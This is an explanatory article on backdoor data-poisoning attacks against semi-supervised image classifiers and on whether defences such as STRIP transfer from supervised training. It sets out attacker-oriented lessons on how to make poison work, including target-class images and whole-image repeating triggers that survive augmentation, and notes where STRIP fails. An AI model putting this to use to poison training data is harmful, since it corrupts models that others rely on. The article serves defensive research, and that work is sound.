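# Backdoor defences and whether they transfer from supervised to semi-supervised learning

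## Backdoor poisoning, pseudo-labels and what it means for a defence to transfer

A backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model through its training. In the form discussed here, the attacker adds a small number of altered examples to the training data. The resulting model classifies ordinary inputs normally but assigns any input containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose (the target class). The rule the model has learned is the backdoor.

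*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Most defences were designed for training sets in which every example has a label. But many image classifiers can now learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, for which the model generates labels as it trains. An attacker who poisons the unlabelled images supplies no labels, so a defence that looks for problems with the labels may have nothing to examine.

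### The stamped image

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu et al. copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (this pixel is dark in all the originals), changed the copies' labels to a digit of their choice, and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true digit and chosen digit. On normal images, the network's error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data. On images with the lit pixel, it gave the chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

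They then did the same to a detector for American traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger. The detector classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The usual check on a new model is to measure its accuracy on images held back from training, and that check is useless here, because none of those images carries the trigger. Backdoor research therefore needs two numbers. Clean accuracy is the ordinary one, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

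$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $y$ is the true class of the input $x$. The condition on the right keeps out inputs that already belong to the target class, since a correct answer on those would look like a success for the attacker.

Most of the numbers in this field come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten equal classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. If the target class is "horse", the attack success rate is measured on the 9,000 test images of other classes, and a rate of 90% means that the model classifies 8,100 of them as horses once the trigger is added.

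### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

Gu and colleagues relabelled their stamped digits, which makes theirs a dirty-label attack. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes images from other classes and labels them as the target class, such as a stamped frog labelled as a horse. This works very well, but anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. To find such images, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and ran it over a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They then inspected the images whose given labels the classifier rated least probable, and found about 20 of the poisoned images in some 300 inspections. Wrong labels also help automatic filters. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that dirty-label poison is often the easiest kind for them to detect.

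In clean-label poisoning, the attacker uses only images that truly belong to the target class. A horse stamped with the trigger is still labelled "horse", so checking the labels reveals no error. In ordinary supervised training, stamping alone makes a weak attack. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. They argue that the model can already recognise a horse from its visible features and so relies little on the trigger. To get a working attack, they first had to alter the images to make the horses harder to recognise.

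These definitions usually depend on the label. The survey, for example, calls an attack dirty-label if the attacker chooses the poisoned input's label. With unlabelled data, the attacker chooses only the image. "Dirty-label" then means that the attacker adds pictures of frogs and hopes the model will learn to treat them as horses, while "clean-label" means that the attacker adds pictures of horses. The difference affects how far a defence's published results can be trusted, because Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against dirty-label attacks.

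### How FixMatch labels its own training data

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled set together. Most of the attack and defence experiments use the FixMatch algorithm (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which combines two older ideas. The first is pseudo-labelling, in which the model assigns a label to an unlabelled example during training and then learns from that label. The second is consistency, the principle that the model should give the same answer for two distorted versions of the same picture.

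Each training step uses a batch of $B = 64$ labelled images and seven times as many unlabelled ones, 448. The labelled images contribute the ordinary supervised loss,

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is a labelled image, $p_b$ its true label and $p_m$ the model's predicted probabilities. $\alpha$ is weak augmentation, a random left-right flip and a shift of up to an eighth of the image's width or height. $H$ is the cross-entropy. For a definite label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class, so it is near zero when the model is confident and right.

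For an unlabelled image $u_b$ the model first looks at a weakly augmented copy and produces probabilities $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$. The most probable class, $\hat{q}_b$, becomes the pseudo-label, but the algorithm uses it only if its probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95. The loss then compares that pseudo-label with the model's prediction on a different copy of the same image, one that has been through strong augmentation $\mathcal{A}$, a heavy random distortion that may shift the colours and blank out part of the picture:

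$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \geq \tau\big)\, H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images, here 7. Training minimises $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, with the weight $\lambda_u$ set to 1 in these experiments.

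Suppose one of the 448 images is a photograph of a horse (the probabilities here are made up). The algorithm flips it and shifts it a few pixels, and the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.97. This is above the 0.95 threshold, so "horse" becomes the pseudo-label. The algorithm then changes the colours of the original photograph and covers a square of it, and the model gives "horse" only 0.60. The loss for the image is $-\ln 0.60$, or about 0.51, and the weight update pushes the model towards predicting "horse" for the altered picture too. If the first probability had been 0.90, the image would have contributed nothing in this step. If the photograph had carried a trigger, the same update could have taught the model to associate the trigger with "horse", along with the mane and the legs. Attacks on unlabelled data exploit this.

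The algorithm does not store the pseudo-label, so the model guesses again with its current weights each time the photograph comes up. Early in training few guesses reach 0.95, so the model learns mostly from the labelled images at first and uses more of the unlabelled ones as it grows confident. In supervised learning an attacker can fix a label for each poisoned image. Here, as Connor and Emanuele (2022) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, the label may change during training, and a poisoned image has no effect until the model is confident about it.

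People use this procedure because it needs far fewer labels. FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, 25 per class, and 88.61% with 40. A model trained with all 50,000 labels reached about 95.4% in *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

Attack and defence papers also use several methods related to FixMatch. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) averages the model's predictions over weakly augmented copies of an image, sharpens the average into a soft label (a set of probabilities rather than a single class), and trains on blends of pairs of images drawn from both the labelled and the unlabelled data. *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) builds on MixMatch. It uses the prediction for one weakly augmented copy as the target for several strongly augmented ones, and adjusts the predictions so that each class appears about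 as often as it does in the labelled set. FlexMatch is FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class, lower for classes that the model is still learning poorly. Like FixMatch, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) trains the model on strongly augmented copies to match its confident prediction on a weakly augmented one, but the target is a sharpened soft label instead of a single class.

### What the attacker can and cannot touch

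Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, was the first to study an attacker who poisons only the unlabelled data of a semi-supervised learner. The victim gathers unlabelled images from the public internet, so anyone who can upload a picture can contribute to the training set. Carlini argues against human review as a defence, because a company that could afford to pay someone to look at every unlabelled image might as well have the images labelled. His attack makes the model misclassify one particular test image without any trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack.

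Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, extended this setting to backdoors. Their attacker can only add images to the unlabelled pool. The labelled images are few and carefully inspected, and the attacker can neither see nor alter them. They are the only data a defender can rely on. The attacker knows the classes and the algorithm but not the network's architecture, and cannot control the training code. Connor and Emanuele assume much the same for FixMatch, describing an attacker who controls the content of the poisoned images but not their training labels.

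The quantities are small. In most of their CIFAR-10 experiments Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 100 images, or 0.2% of the 50,000 in the training set. But the trusted labelled set for FixMatch also held only 100 images, ten from each class. If all the poison comes from one class, as it does in a clean-label attack, the model trains on ten poisoned horses for every horse that somebody has checked. With 448 unlabelled images in a step, an average step includes about 0.9 of a poisoned image, and over the 200,000 steps of their main experiments each poisoned image comes up roughly 1,800 times. (MixMatch needs more help, and they gave it 4,000 labels.)

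Most published defences assume that the defender has a clean holdout set, meaning trusted examples that were not used in training. Abad and colleagues describe this as a standard assumption of the literature. A semi-supervised learner also has trusted examples, but there may be only a hundred, and it has already trained on them. Setting some aside for the defence would leave even fewer for training.

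### Three conditions for transfer

A defence transfers from supervised to semi-supervised learning if it meets three conditions:

1. The defender can run it without training labels.
2. The premise on which it rests still holds.
3. It lowers the attack success rate at a tolerable cost in clean accuracy.

A defence that needs labels can nearly always run on pseudo-labels instead, but that isn't enough for it to transfer. A hypothetical defence, the disagreement filter, shows why. The defender trains a small classifier on the trusted labelled set, runs it over the rest of the training data, and removes every image whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. This relies on poisoned images having labels that don't match their content, so it is sensible against dirty-label poison in a supervised training set. If an image of a frog is stamped with the trigger and labelled "horse", the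 classifier predicts "frog" and the filter removes the image.

The same filter can run on an unlabelled pool, with pseudo-labels in place of labels, so it meets the first condition. But the model now assigns the labels, so the attacker no longer introduces a conflict between label and content. The filter's premise therefore fails whichever images the attacker chose. The model and the classifier both label a stamped horse "horse", so the filter keeps it. They would most likely both label a stamped frog "frog", so it would stay too. The filter instead removes images that a classifier trained on 100 examples gets wrong, which are largely the unusual horses and awkwardly posed frogs from which the model had most to learn. Clean accuracy would probably fall and the backdoor would remain.

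Only an experiment can settle the last condition. Even if a defence's premise holds, the signal can be too faint to use, or a repair can remove the backdoor but ruin the model. There is no agreed limit on how much accuracy a defence may lose. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by further training on the labelled set, they aimed to keep clean accuracy within 10% of its undefended level, which is generous when an attack takes almost no effort to mount. Conversely, a defence whose premise is false may still lower the attack success rate in some experiment by accident, but there is then little reason to expect the same result against another trigger.

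### When each family of defences acts

Defences act at different stages of a model's lifecycle, and the stage determines what the defender can use. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 32 defences, groups them into four stages, and *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses the same grouping.

| Stage | What the defender does | Main families | What the defender works from |
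|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Finds and removes suspicious images | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The dataset, often with some clean examples |
| During training | Changes the training procedure so that poison has less effect | Detection from how the model trains; semi-supervised training used as a defence | The dataset and control of the training run |
| After training | Inspects or repairs the finished model | Neural Cleanse; pruning, fine-tuning and distillation | The model, usually with some clean examples |
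| At test time | Screens each input as it arrives | STRIP and similar input filters | The model, usually with some clean examples |

Some defences span more than one stage. Activation clustering and spectral signatures clean the dataset before the final training run, but they find the poison by examining the activations of a model already trained on it. That may be why Wu and colleagues list activation clustering before training in their text and after training in their table. In the semi-supervised case, this preliminary model would itself have to learn from pseudo-labels, and it would learn the backdoor too. STRIP appears in the benchmark twice, as a screen for test inputs and as a filter for training data. Carlini's defence for unlabelled data also spans two stages. He trains a model while recording its predictions, removes the examples whose predictions look suspicious, and trains again.

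Defences that act after training are the most common. Abad and colleagues, who use three stages rather than four, place nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed after training and 33% during it. Defences that act after training are also the easiest to carry over. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note, they start from a finished model, so a defender can apply them directly to a semi-supervised one, even though labels are missing from its training data. But they usually need clean data. In the BackdoorBench table, 23 of the 32 defences, from all stages but one, take clean examples as input. Carlini expected fine-tuning to work as well on a semi-supervised model as on any other if there was enough clean data, but saw that requirement as the obstacle, because somebody with a large clean dataset would be unlikely to have chosen semi-supervised learning.

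## How poisoned images without labels plant a backdoor

An attacker who poisons unlabelled images can influence their labels only through the images themselves. Many attacks from supervised learning fail under this restriction. Those that still work mostly use images the model would label as the target class anyway, with triggers that survive heavy distortion.

### Steering the label of one image

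Carlini's attack steers the model's guesses by adding blended images to the unlabelled pool. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a frog as a horse. Adding only that photograph achieves nothing, because the model will most likely label it "frog". The attacker also adds a chain of images that starts with a horse from the labelled set and ends with the frog, each containing a little less horse and a little more frog than the one before.

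The model learns the first image quickly because it has the true label. Neural networks tend to give similar answers for similar pictures, so the model soon becomes confident that the second image is a horse as well. Once that confidence passes the threshold, the model trains on the second image as a horse, which raises its confidence about the third. Carlini saved the model's predictions throughout one FixMatch run and could see the label spread from one image to the next. After ten epochs (rounds of training) the model classified the first image correctly, and around epoch 80 it began to give the last image the attacker's label.

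When chains made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, the attack on FixMatch succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts across three datasets. Across FixMatch, MixMatch and UDA, the success rate was 67% at that level of poisoning and 91% at 0.5%. Supervised clean-label attacks with the same aim needed to poison about 1% of the labelled data.

More accurate algorithms were easier to poison. The attack rarely worked on four older algorithms that reached only about 60% accuracy. To check whether accuracy was the cause, Carlini deliberately trained the three newer algorithms badly, with a smaller network and fewer steps. The attack then worked less often on them too. He suspects that better algorithms extract more from the unlabelled data. Extra labels did not always help. Increasing the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's successes on MixMatch from five in eight attempts to one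 in eight, but successes on FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

The attack depends heavily on knowing one of the labelled images. When Carlini started the chain from a horse outside the labelled set, the model gave both ends the same label, but it was usually neither "horse" nor "frog". By chance, some blended image in the middle had passed the confidence threshold first, and its label spread in both directions. Even after he changed the attack to steady the starting label, only 24 of 48 attempts succeeded at the higher poison rates he tried, all at 1%.

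The attack changes the model's answer for only one picture, so it is not a backdoor, which has to work on thousands of test images that the attacker has never seen. The success rates also measure different things. Carlini's attack made the model misclassify one image in seven out of eight training runs, whereas an attack success rate of 88% means that a single model misclassifies 88% of triggered images.

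Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to turn the chain into a backdoor by running it from a clean image of the target class to the same image with a strong trigger. The model gave every image the intended label, but the attack success rate stayed low. They suspect that the trigger was too weak in many of the images for the model to learn it. Poisoned images therefore need the right label to plant a backdoor, but the label alone is not enough. A defence built to find Carlini's chains may also miss a backdoor attack, because the attack may not use them.

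### What the trigger comes to predict

A small calculation makes clear why the source of the label matters so much. Take the poisoned images whose pseudo-labels pass the threshold at some point in training, and call this set $P$. The share of them that the model labels as class $y$ is

$$\pi_y = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{u \in P} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{q}(u) = y\big)$$

where $\hat{q}(u)$ is the pseudo-label of image $u$. If the model could see only the trigger and not the rest of the picture, it would minimise its cross-entropy loss by predicting exactly these shares.

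In a supervised dirty-label attack, the attacker labels every poisoned image "horse", so $\pi_{\text{horse}} = 1$ and the trigger perfectly predicts "horse". If the poisoned images are instead unlabelled and spread evenly over the nine other classes, and the model labels them all correctly, each of those classes gets a share of 1/9 and "horse" gets 0. The trigger is then, if anything, evidence against "horse". If the attacker poisoned only images of frogs, the trigger would predict "frog", as in a clean-label attack for the wrong class. If the attacker poisons only images of horses, $\pi_{\text{horse}}$ is close to 1 even though the attacker supplies no labels.

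The trigger must also be useful to the model during training, and Turner and colleagues argued that it is of little use when the horse is easy to recognise. But FixMatch computes its loss on a strongly augmented copy, where the horse may be hard to see. The trigger can then help the model match the pseudo-label, as long as it is still visible in that copy and has not been cropped away.

### Why the older attacks fail

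Shejwalkar and colleagues tested existing attacks and one of their own on MixMatch, ReMixMatch, UDA, FixMatch and FlexMatch. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, SVHN contains photographs of digits from house numbers, and STL-10 has 100,000 unlabelled photographs and 5,000 labelled ones. The poisoned share was again mostly 0.2%, which is about 150 images for SVHN and 200 for STL-10.

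On CIFAR-10 the older attacks did badly. The ranges here run over the five algorithms:

| Attack | Classes of the poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeHiB, attacker has the labelled data | Target and others | 10.9–35.8% |
| DeHiB, attacker lacks the labelled data | Target and others | 0.9–1.2% |
| BadNets, clean-label version | Target only | 0.0–10.2% |
| Label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues | Target only | 0.0–1.1% |
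| Narcissus | Target only | 0.0–2.2% |

DeHiB was the only attack in this group designed for semi-supervised learning. *DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported that the attack could plant a backdoor through unlabelled images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It tries to get around the labelling problem with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to make a model misclassify the image. If the perturbation leads the model to label a frog as a horse, the model will learn to associate a trigger added to the frog image with "horse".

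The attacker needs a model that resembles the victim's to compute the perturbation, and DeHiB trains one on the victim's own labelled data. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the attack on FixMatch with that data, its success rate was 35.8%. It fell to 0.9% when they gave the attacker the same number of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images instead. They attribute the failure to augmentation, because shifting or cropping an image is often enough to break an adversarial perturbation. The model then gives the poisoned images a mixture of labels and doesn't learn to associate the trigger with any one of them.

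Another reason for the gap between these results and the original claim is that DeHiB assumes a victim who first trains on the labelled images and only then continues with the unlabelled ones, as Feng and Li (2023) point out in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*. FixMatch and similar methods use both from the first step. A model that has finished its supervised training presumably makes more predictable guesses than one that is still learning the classes.

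Clean-label BadNets fails for a different reason. It stamps a small pattern on images of the target class, so the model gives them the label the attacker wants. But strong augmentation often covers or crops out the pattern before the model can learn from it. The missing labels seem to have little to do with this failure. In ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and colleagues got the same attack to a success rate of 83.4% by stamping 5% of the training set, which is half the images in the target class. When they added strong augmentation and changed nothing else, the success rate fell to 0.0%.

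The opposite happens with Narcissus, an attack that adds a faint image-wide pattern optimised to resemble the target class. Its success rate reached 99.5% in supervised training on CIFAR-10 with strong augmentation and only 0.2% of the data poisoned, but never exceeded 2.2% in semi-supervised learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. If the target class is horse, a supervised training set already labels each poisoned horse "horse", but in semi-supervised learning the model has to assign that label itself, and the pattern makes this harder. In their examples, the model labelled poisoned horses as a deer, a cat and a bird after cropping.

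### Triggers that survive augmentation

From these failures, Shejwalkar and colleagues drew three lessons for an attacker. The poisoned images should come from the target class. The trigger should cover the whole image, so that cropping cannot remove it. The trigger should also withstand noise, and its pattern should repeat, so that any part that survives is enough to plant the backdoor.

They built an attack on these lessons by adding a whole-image trigger to ordinary images of the target class. It gave these attack success rates:

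| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not run |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not run |

The UDA result on CIFAR-10 used 0.1% poison. The attack's success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations and was between 49.8% and 57.1% in the other four. These figures are medians of five runs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and of three for STL-10. CIFAR-100 had only one run per algorithm because training took so long. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%.

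Two of the four weak results come from FlexMatch. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that FlexMatch uses fewer images from a class as the model grows more confident about it, and that the trigger raises this confidence. They use this to explain a drop in clean accuracy on the target class, but it might also explain the weaker backdoor, since the algorithm would discard some of the poisoned images along with the clean ones. It cannot be the full explanation, because the attack on FlexMatch reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10.

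When FixMatch was trained with "horse" as the target class, the average pseudo-label of the poisoned images moved towards the number that stands for "horse", and the attack success rate rose after some delay. This average is a crude measure, since a mixture of frogs and ships can have the same average class number as a set of horses. For ReMixMatch, the measure was instead the model's confidence in "horse", which started low and then rose sharply. The backdoor again formed afterwards. In both cases the model had to learn to recognise the target class before it could pick up the trigger.

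The attack should then work less well when it targets classes that the model often misclassifies, and it mostly did. FixMatch correctly classified only 72% of the birds and 65% of the cats in CIFAR-10, and attacks aimed at those classes were weaker. But attacks aimed at frogs and ships succeeded only about 65% of the time, even though the model classified both accurately. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the model does not rely on the trigger. The success rate was above 60% for most target classes, but the high figures in the table do not hold for every target.

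Poisoning more images did not always make the attack more effective. Among poisoned shares from 0.1% to 0.5% of the training data, the attack worked best between 0.2% and 0.4%. With too few poisoned images, the model did not learn the trigger, and with too many, it gave some of them the wrong labels. FixMatch was trained for 50,000 steps in these tests instead of 200,000, so longer runs might have given a different result. Other attacks work well at 1%, so the decline is not general.

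The evidence for the third lesson is thinner than for the other two. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried three other image-wide patterns, which they describe as non-repeating, and report without figures that all three failed. But they acknowledge in *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* that two of them are somewhat repetitive. Repetition may help, but these failures do not isolate its effect.

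### The same poison from a different class

Feng and Li tested the first lesson more directly by changing only the class of the poisoned images. They used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 500 poisoned ones (1% of the training set), with "ship" as the target class.

Feng and Li first tried BadNets and DeNeB, a second attack from the group behind DeHiB, on images from classes other than the target, and both attacks failed. DeNeB's success rate was between 8.45% and 9.26% on three semi-supervised algorithms, including FixMatch. When they poisoned images of ships, the target class, it rose to between 18.9% and 30.12%. Feng and Li also plotted how a FixMatch model represented the poisoned images from other classes internally, and these gradually grouped by their true classes. Semi-supervised training thus corrected the attacker's wrong labels, which supervised training would have pushed the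 model to accept.

The contrast is much larger with Feng and Li's own attack, in which a separate network generates a faint pattern for each image. With FixMatch, the attack reached 97.12% when the 500 poisoned images were all ships and 8.79% when they came from different classes.

Feng and Li compare the success rates of their failed attacks to the 10% that random guessing would give. But a model that ignores the trigger still classifies a triggered frog as a frog, and only rarely as a ship. Shejwalkar and colleagues counted only test images from classes other than the target, and accordingly measured 0.0% on models without a backdoor. Feng and Li probably got 8.79% because they counted all test images, a tenth of which are ships. If so, both that figure and the roughly 1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues found for DeHiB come from models that learned nothing from the trigger.

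Clean-label poison works about as well whether a person or the model supplies the label. When Feng and Li put some of the poisoned ship images in the labelled set with their correct labels, the attack still had a 96.89% success rate.

Their attack is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the lessons from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found adversarial perturbations too fragile. Its patterns resemble such perturbations, but it still reached 87% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 29% to 80% on SVHN across six algorithms. The lowest figure on both datasets came from VAT, an algorithm that trains the model to resist adversarial perturbations. Small triggers did not always fail either. Clean-label BadNets reached only 22.27% on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, but 67.21% on SVHN.

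Feng and Li's attacker had easier conditions, though. They used five times as many poisoned CIFAR-10 images as Shejwalkar and colleagues, and forty times as many labelled images for FixMatch, which should make the pseudo-labels more reliable. They call their attacker "zero-knowledge", but in the main experiments they trained its pattern generator on the same dataset as the victim. The attack still reached 94.25% when they trained the generator on CIFAR-100 with images of ships added. The lessons about the trigger therefore look more like good advice for an attacker with 100 poisoned images than strict requirements. Both sets of experiments support the lesson about the target class.

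### When perturbed images work

Connor and Emanuele got high success rates with a kind of attack that had failed almost completely for Shejwalkar and colleagues. They started from the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which perturbs the images before adding the trigger. They poisoned 1% of the data and varied the perturbation strength.

At moderate strength the attack reached 93.6% against FixMatch, compared with 82.6% in supervised learning. At high strength it failed against FixMatch. The pseudo-labels account for this. In supervised learning the image keeps the label "horse" however much the attacker distorts it, and the distortion pushes the model to rely on the trigger. In semi-supervised learning the model assigns the label itself, so the attacker has to distort the image enough to make the trigger useful, but not so much that the model stops labelling it a horse.

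The attack success rate also stayed low for a long stretch of training and then rose sharply. A feedback loop would produce this pattern. At first only a few poisoned images pass the confidence threshold as horses, and from these the model learns a weak link between the trigger and "horse". That link makes it more confident that other images with the trigger are horses, so more of them pass the threshold and strengthen the link. Supervised learning has no such loop, because every poisoned image has its final label from the first step. Because of this delay, a model can look clean to a defender for much of its training and still end up with a backdoor.

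The label-consistent attack had a success rate of at most 1.1% for Shejwalkar and colleagues, perhaps partly because they used 100 poisoned images, a fifth as many as Connor and Emanuele. But the number of images cannot fully explain the low success rate, because Feng and Li ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch at 1% poison and got only 23.45%.

The trigger probably explains much of the rest. Feng and Li used one small patch in a fixed place, which strong augmentation can cover. Connor and Emanuele used a trigger that repeats in several places in the image, so some of it usually survives. In explaining the failure, Shejwalkar and colleagues treat the adversarial perturbation itself as the trigger, and a perturbation does not survive augmentation well. They also report that the model gave the perturbed images the wrong labels even under weak augmentation, as one would expect if the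 perturbation were too strong. The three experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of labelled images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### The attacks a defence has to face

Researchers who design defences for semi-supervised learning now assume an attacker who poisons only the unlabelled images, as in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025). *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to the labelled data, and defends against an attack that reaches 97% success with a 0.2% poisoning rate. The 97% matches the best results of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but their attack reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, the most common test case.

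The attacks that work in this setting are mostly clean-label, and their triggers withstand augmentation, usually because they cover the image or repeat across it. A defence that looks for wrong labels therefore cannot detect most of these attacks, and one that looks for a small patch may miss the trigger.

Dirty-label poison might still plant a backdoor if the attacker can predict the model's guesses well enough. DeHiB reached 35.8% on FixMatch when the attacker had the labelled data, and Carlini's chains regularly lead a model to give one image a false label. But a defence that stops only dirty-label attacks would not stop the more effective ones.

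## Filtering suspicious inputs at test time and in the unlabelled pool

A defender can try to recognise the trigger when the attacker submits a triggered image to the finished model, or earlier, while the poisoned images are still in the unlabelled pool. Both kinds of filter can run without labels, so they can still be used in semi-supervised learning. How much they catch varies widely with the dataset and the training algorithm.

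### How STRIP tests an input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known filter for test inputs. It relies on a trigger dominating the model's prediction even after the image is blended with another picture. If a clean photograph of a frog is overlaid with a ship, the model should change its answer or become unsure. If the frog photograph contains a trigger for "horse", the model should still answer "horse" whatever the overlay.

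STRIP makes $N$ copies of the incoming image $x$ and blends each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set the defender trusts. The model classifies all the blends, and STRIP averages the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. The entropy of a prediction is 0 if one class gets all the probability and about 3.32 if ten classes share it equally. STRIP rejects the input if the average entropy over the blends falls below a boundary.

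The defender has no triggered images, so they set that boundary by running clean images through the same procedure, fitting a normal distribution to the entropies, and choosing what share of clean inputs to reject. For one CIFAR-10 model, Gao and colleagues found a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and set the boundary at 0.28 to reject 1% of clean inputs.

The following example uses that boundary, three blends and made-up probabilities (Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 blends):

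| Blended with | Clean frog | Entropy | Frog with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | frog 0.50, ship 0.50 | 1.00 | horse 0.98, ship 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Cat | frog 0.60, cat 0.40 | 0.97 | horse 0.99, cat 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Truck | truck 0.90, frog 0.10 | 0.47 | horse 0.95, truck 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.81 | | 0.17 |

STRIP accepts the clean frog and rejects the triggered one.

STRIP's formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, which differs slightly from Gao and colleagues' description of the method as a test of whether the answer changes from blend to blend. Suppose the model classified the clean frog's three blends as a ship, a cat and a truck, each with a probability of 0.99. The answers would all differ, but the average entropy would be only 0.08, so STRIP would reject the frog. The method therefore also needs the model's predictions to be uncertain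 for blends of clean images.

The trusted images need no labels. In semi-supervised learning the defender could use the labelled set for this, although the model has already trained on those images and may be unusually confident about them. If the set has only 100 images, a 1% boundary also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution.

### Detection rates in supervised learning

On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues tested one small and one large trigger, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. STRIP missed none of the triggered images, even with the boundary set to reject only 0.5% of clean ones. With the small trigger, every triggered image had an entropy below $10^{-8}$, while every clean image had an entropy of at least 0.029. STRIP did worst on MNIST, where it missed 1.85% of digits with a small square when set to reject 1% of clean ones.

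They also tried a cartoon picture laid over the entire image at 70% transparency. STRIP again separated the triggered images from the clean ones perfectly, but by a narrow margin. The highest entropy among triggered images was 0.0024, and the lowest among clean images was 0.0035. So covering the whole image with a trigger is not enough to defeat STRIP, at least in a supervised model.

These backdoors all had attack success rates of at least 99.8%. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against one backdoor that worked only on images from seven of the ten classes, even though its success rate on those classes was 98.2%. This suggests that the attack success rate is an imperfect guide to whether STRIP will work, because it is measured on unblended images, whereas STRIP depends on the trigger still determining the prediction when images are blended.

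### STRIP on semi-supervised models

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran STRIP against their own whole-image trigger on four semi-supervised models, with these results:

| Dataset and algorithm | Attack success rate | Trains on blended images | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1% | No | Caught over 90% of triggered inputs |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1% | No | Failed |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3% | Yes | Failed |
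| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7% | Yes | Failed |

The paper describes the three failures as complete but gives no detection rates for them. It attributes them to STRIP working only when the backdoor is very well installed, and the order of the success rates is consistent with this explanation.

The explanation needs to be more precise, though. If the trigger dominated the prediction in every image on which the backdoor works, STRIP would still catch about 88% of the triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch. The rest would be mostly harmless, since the model would classify them correctly. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that most of the triggered images STRIP missed no longer activated the backdoor.

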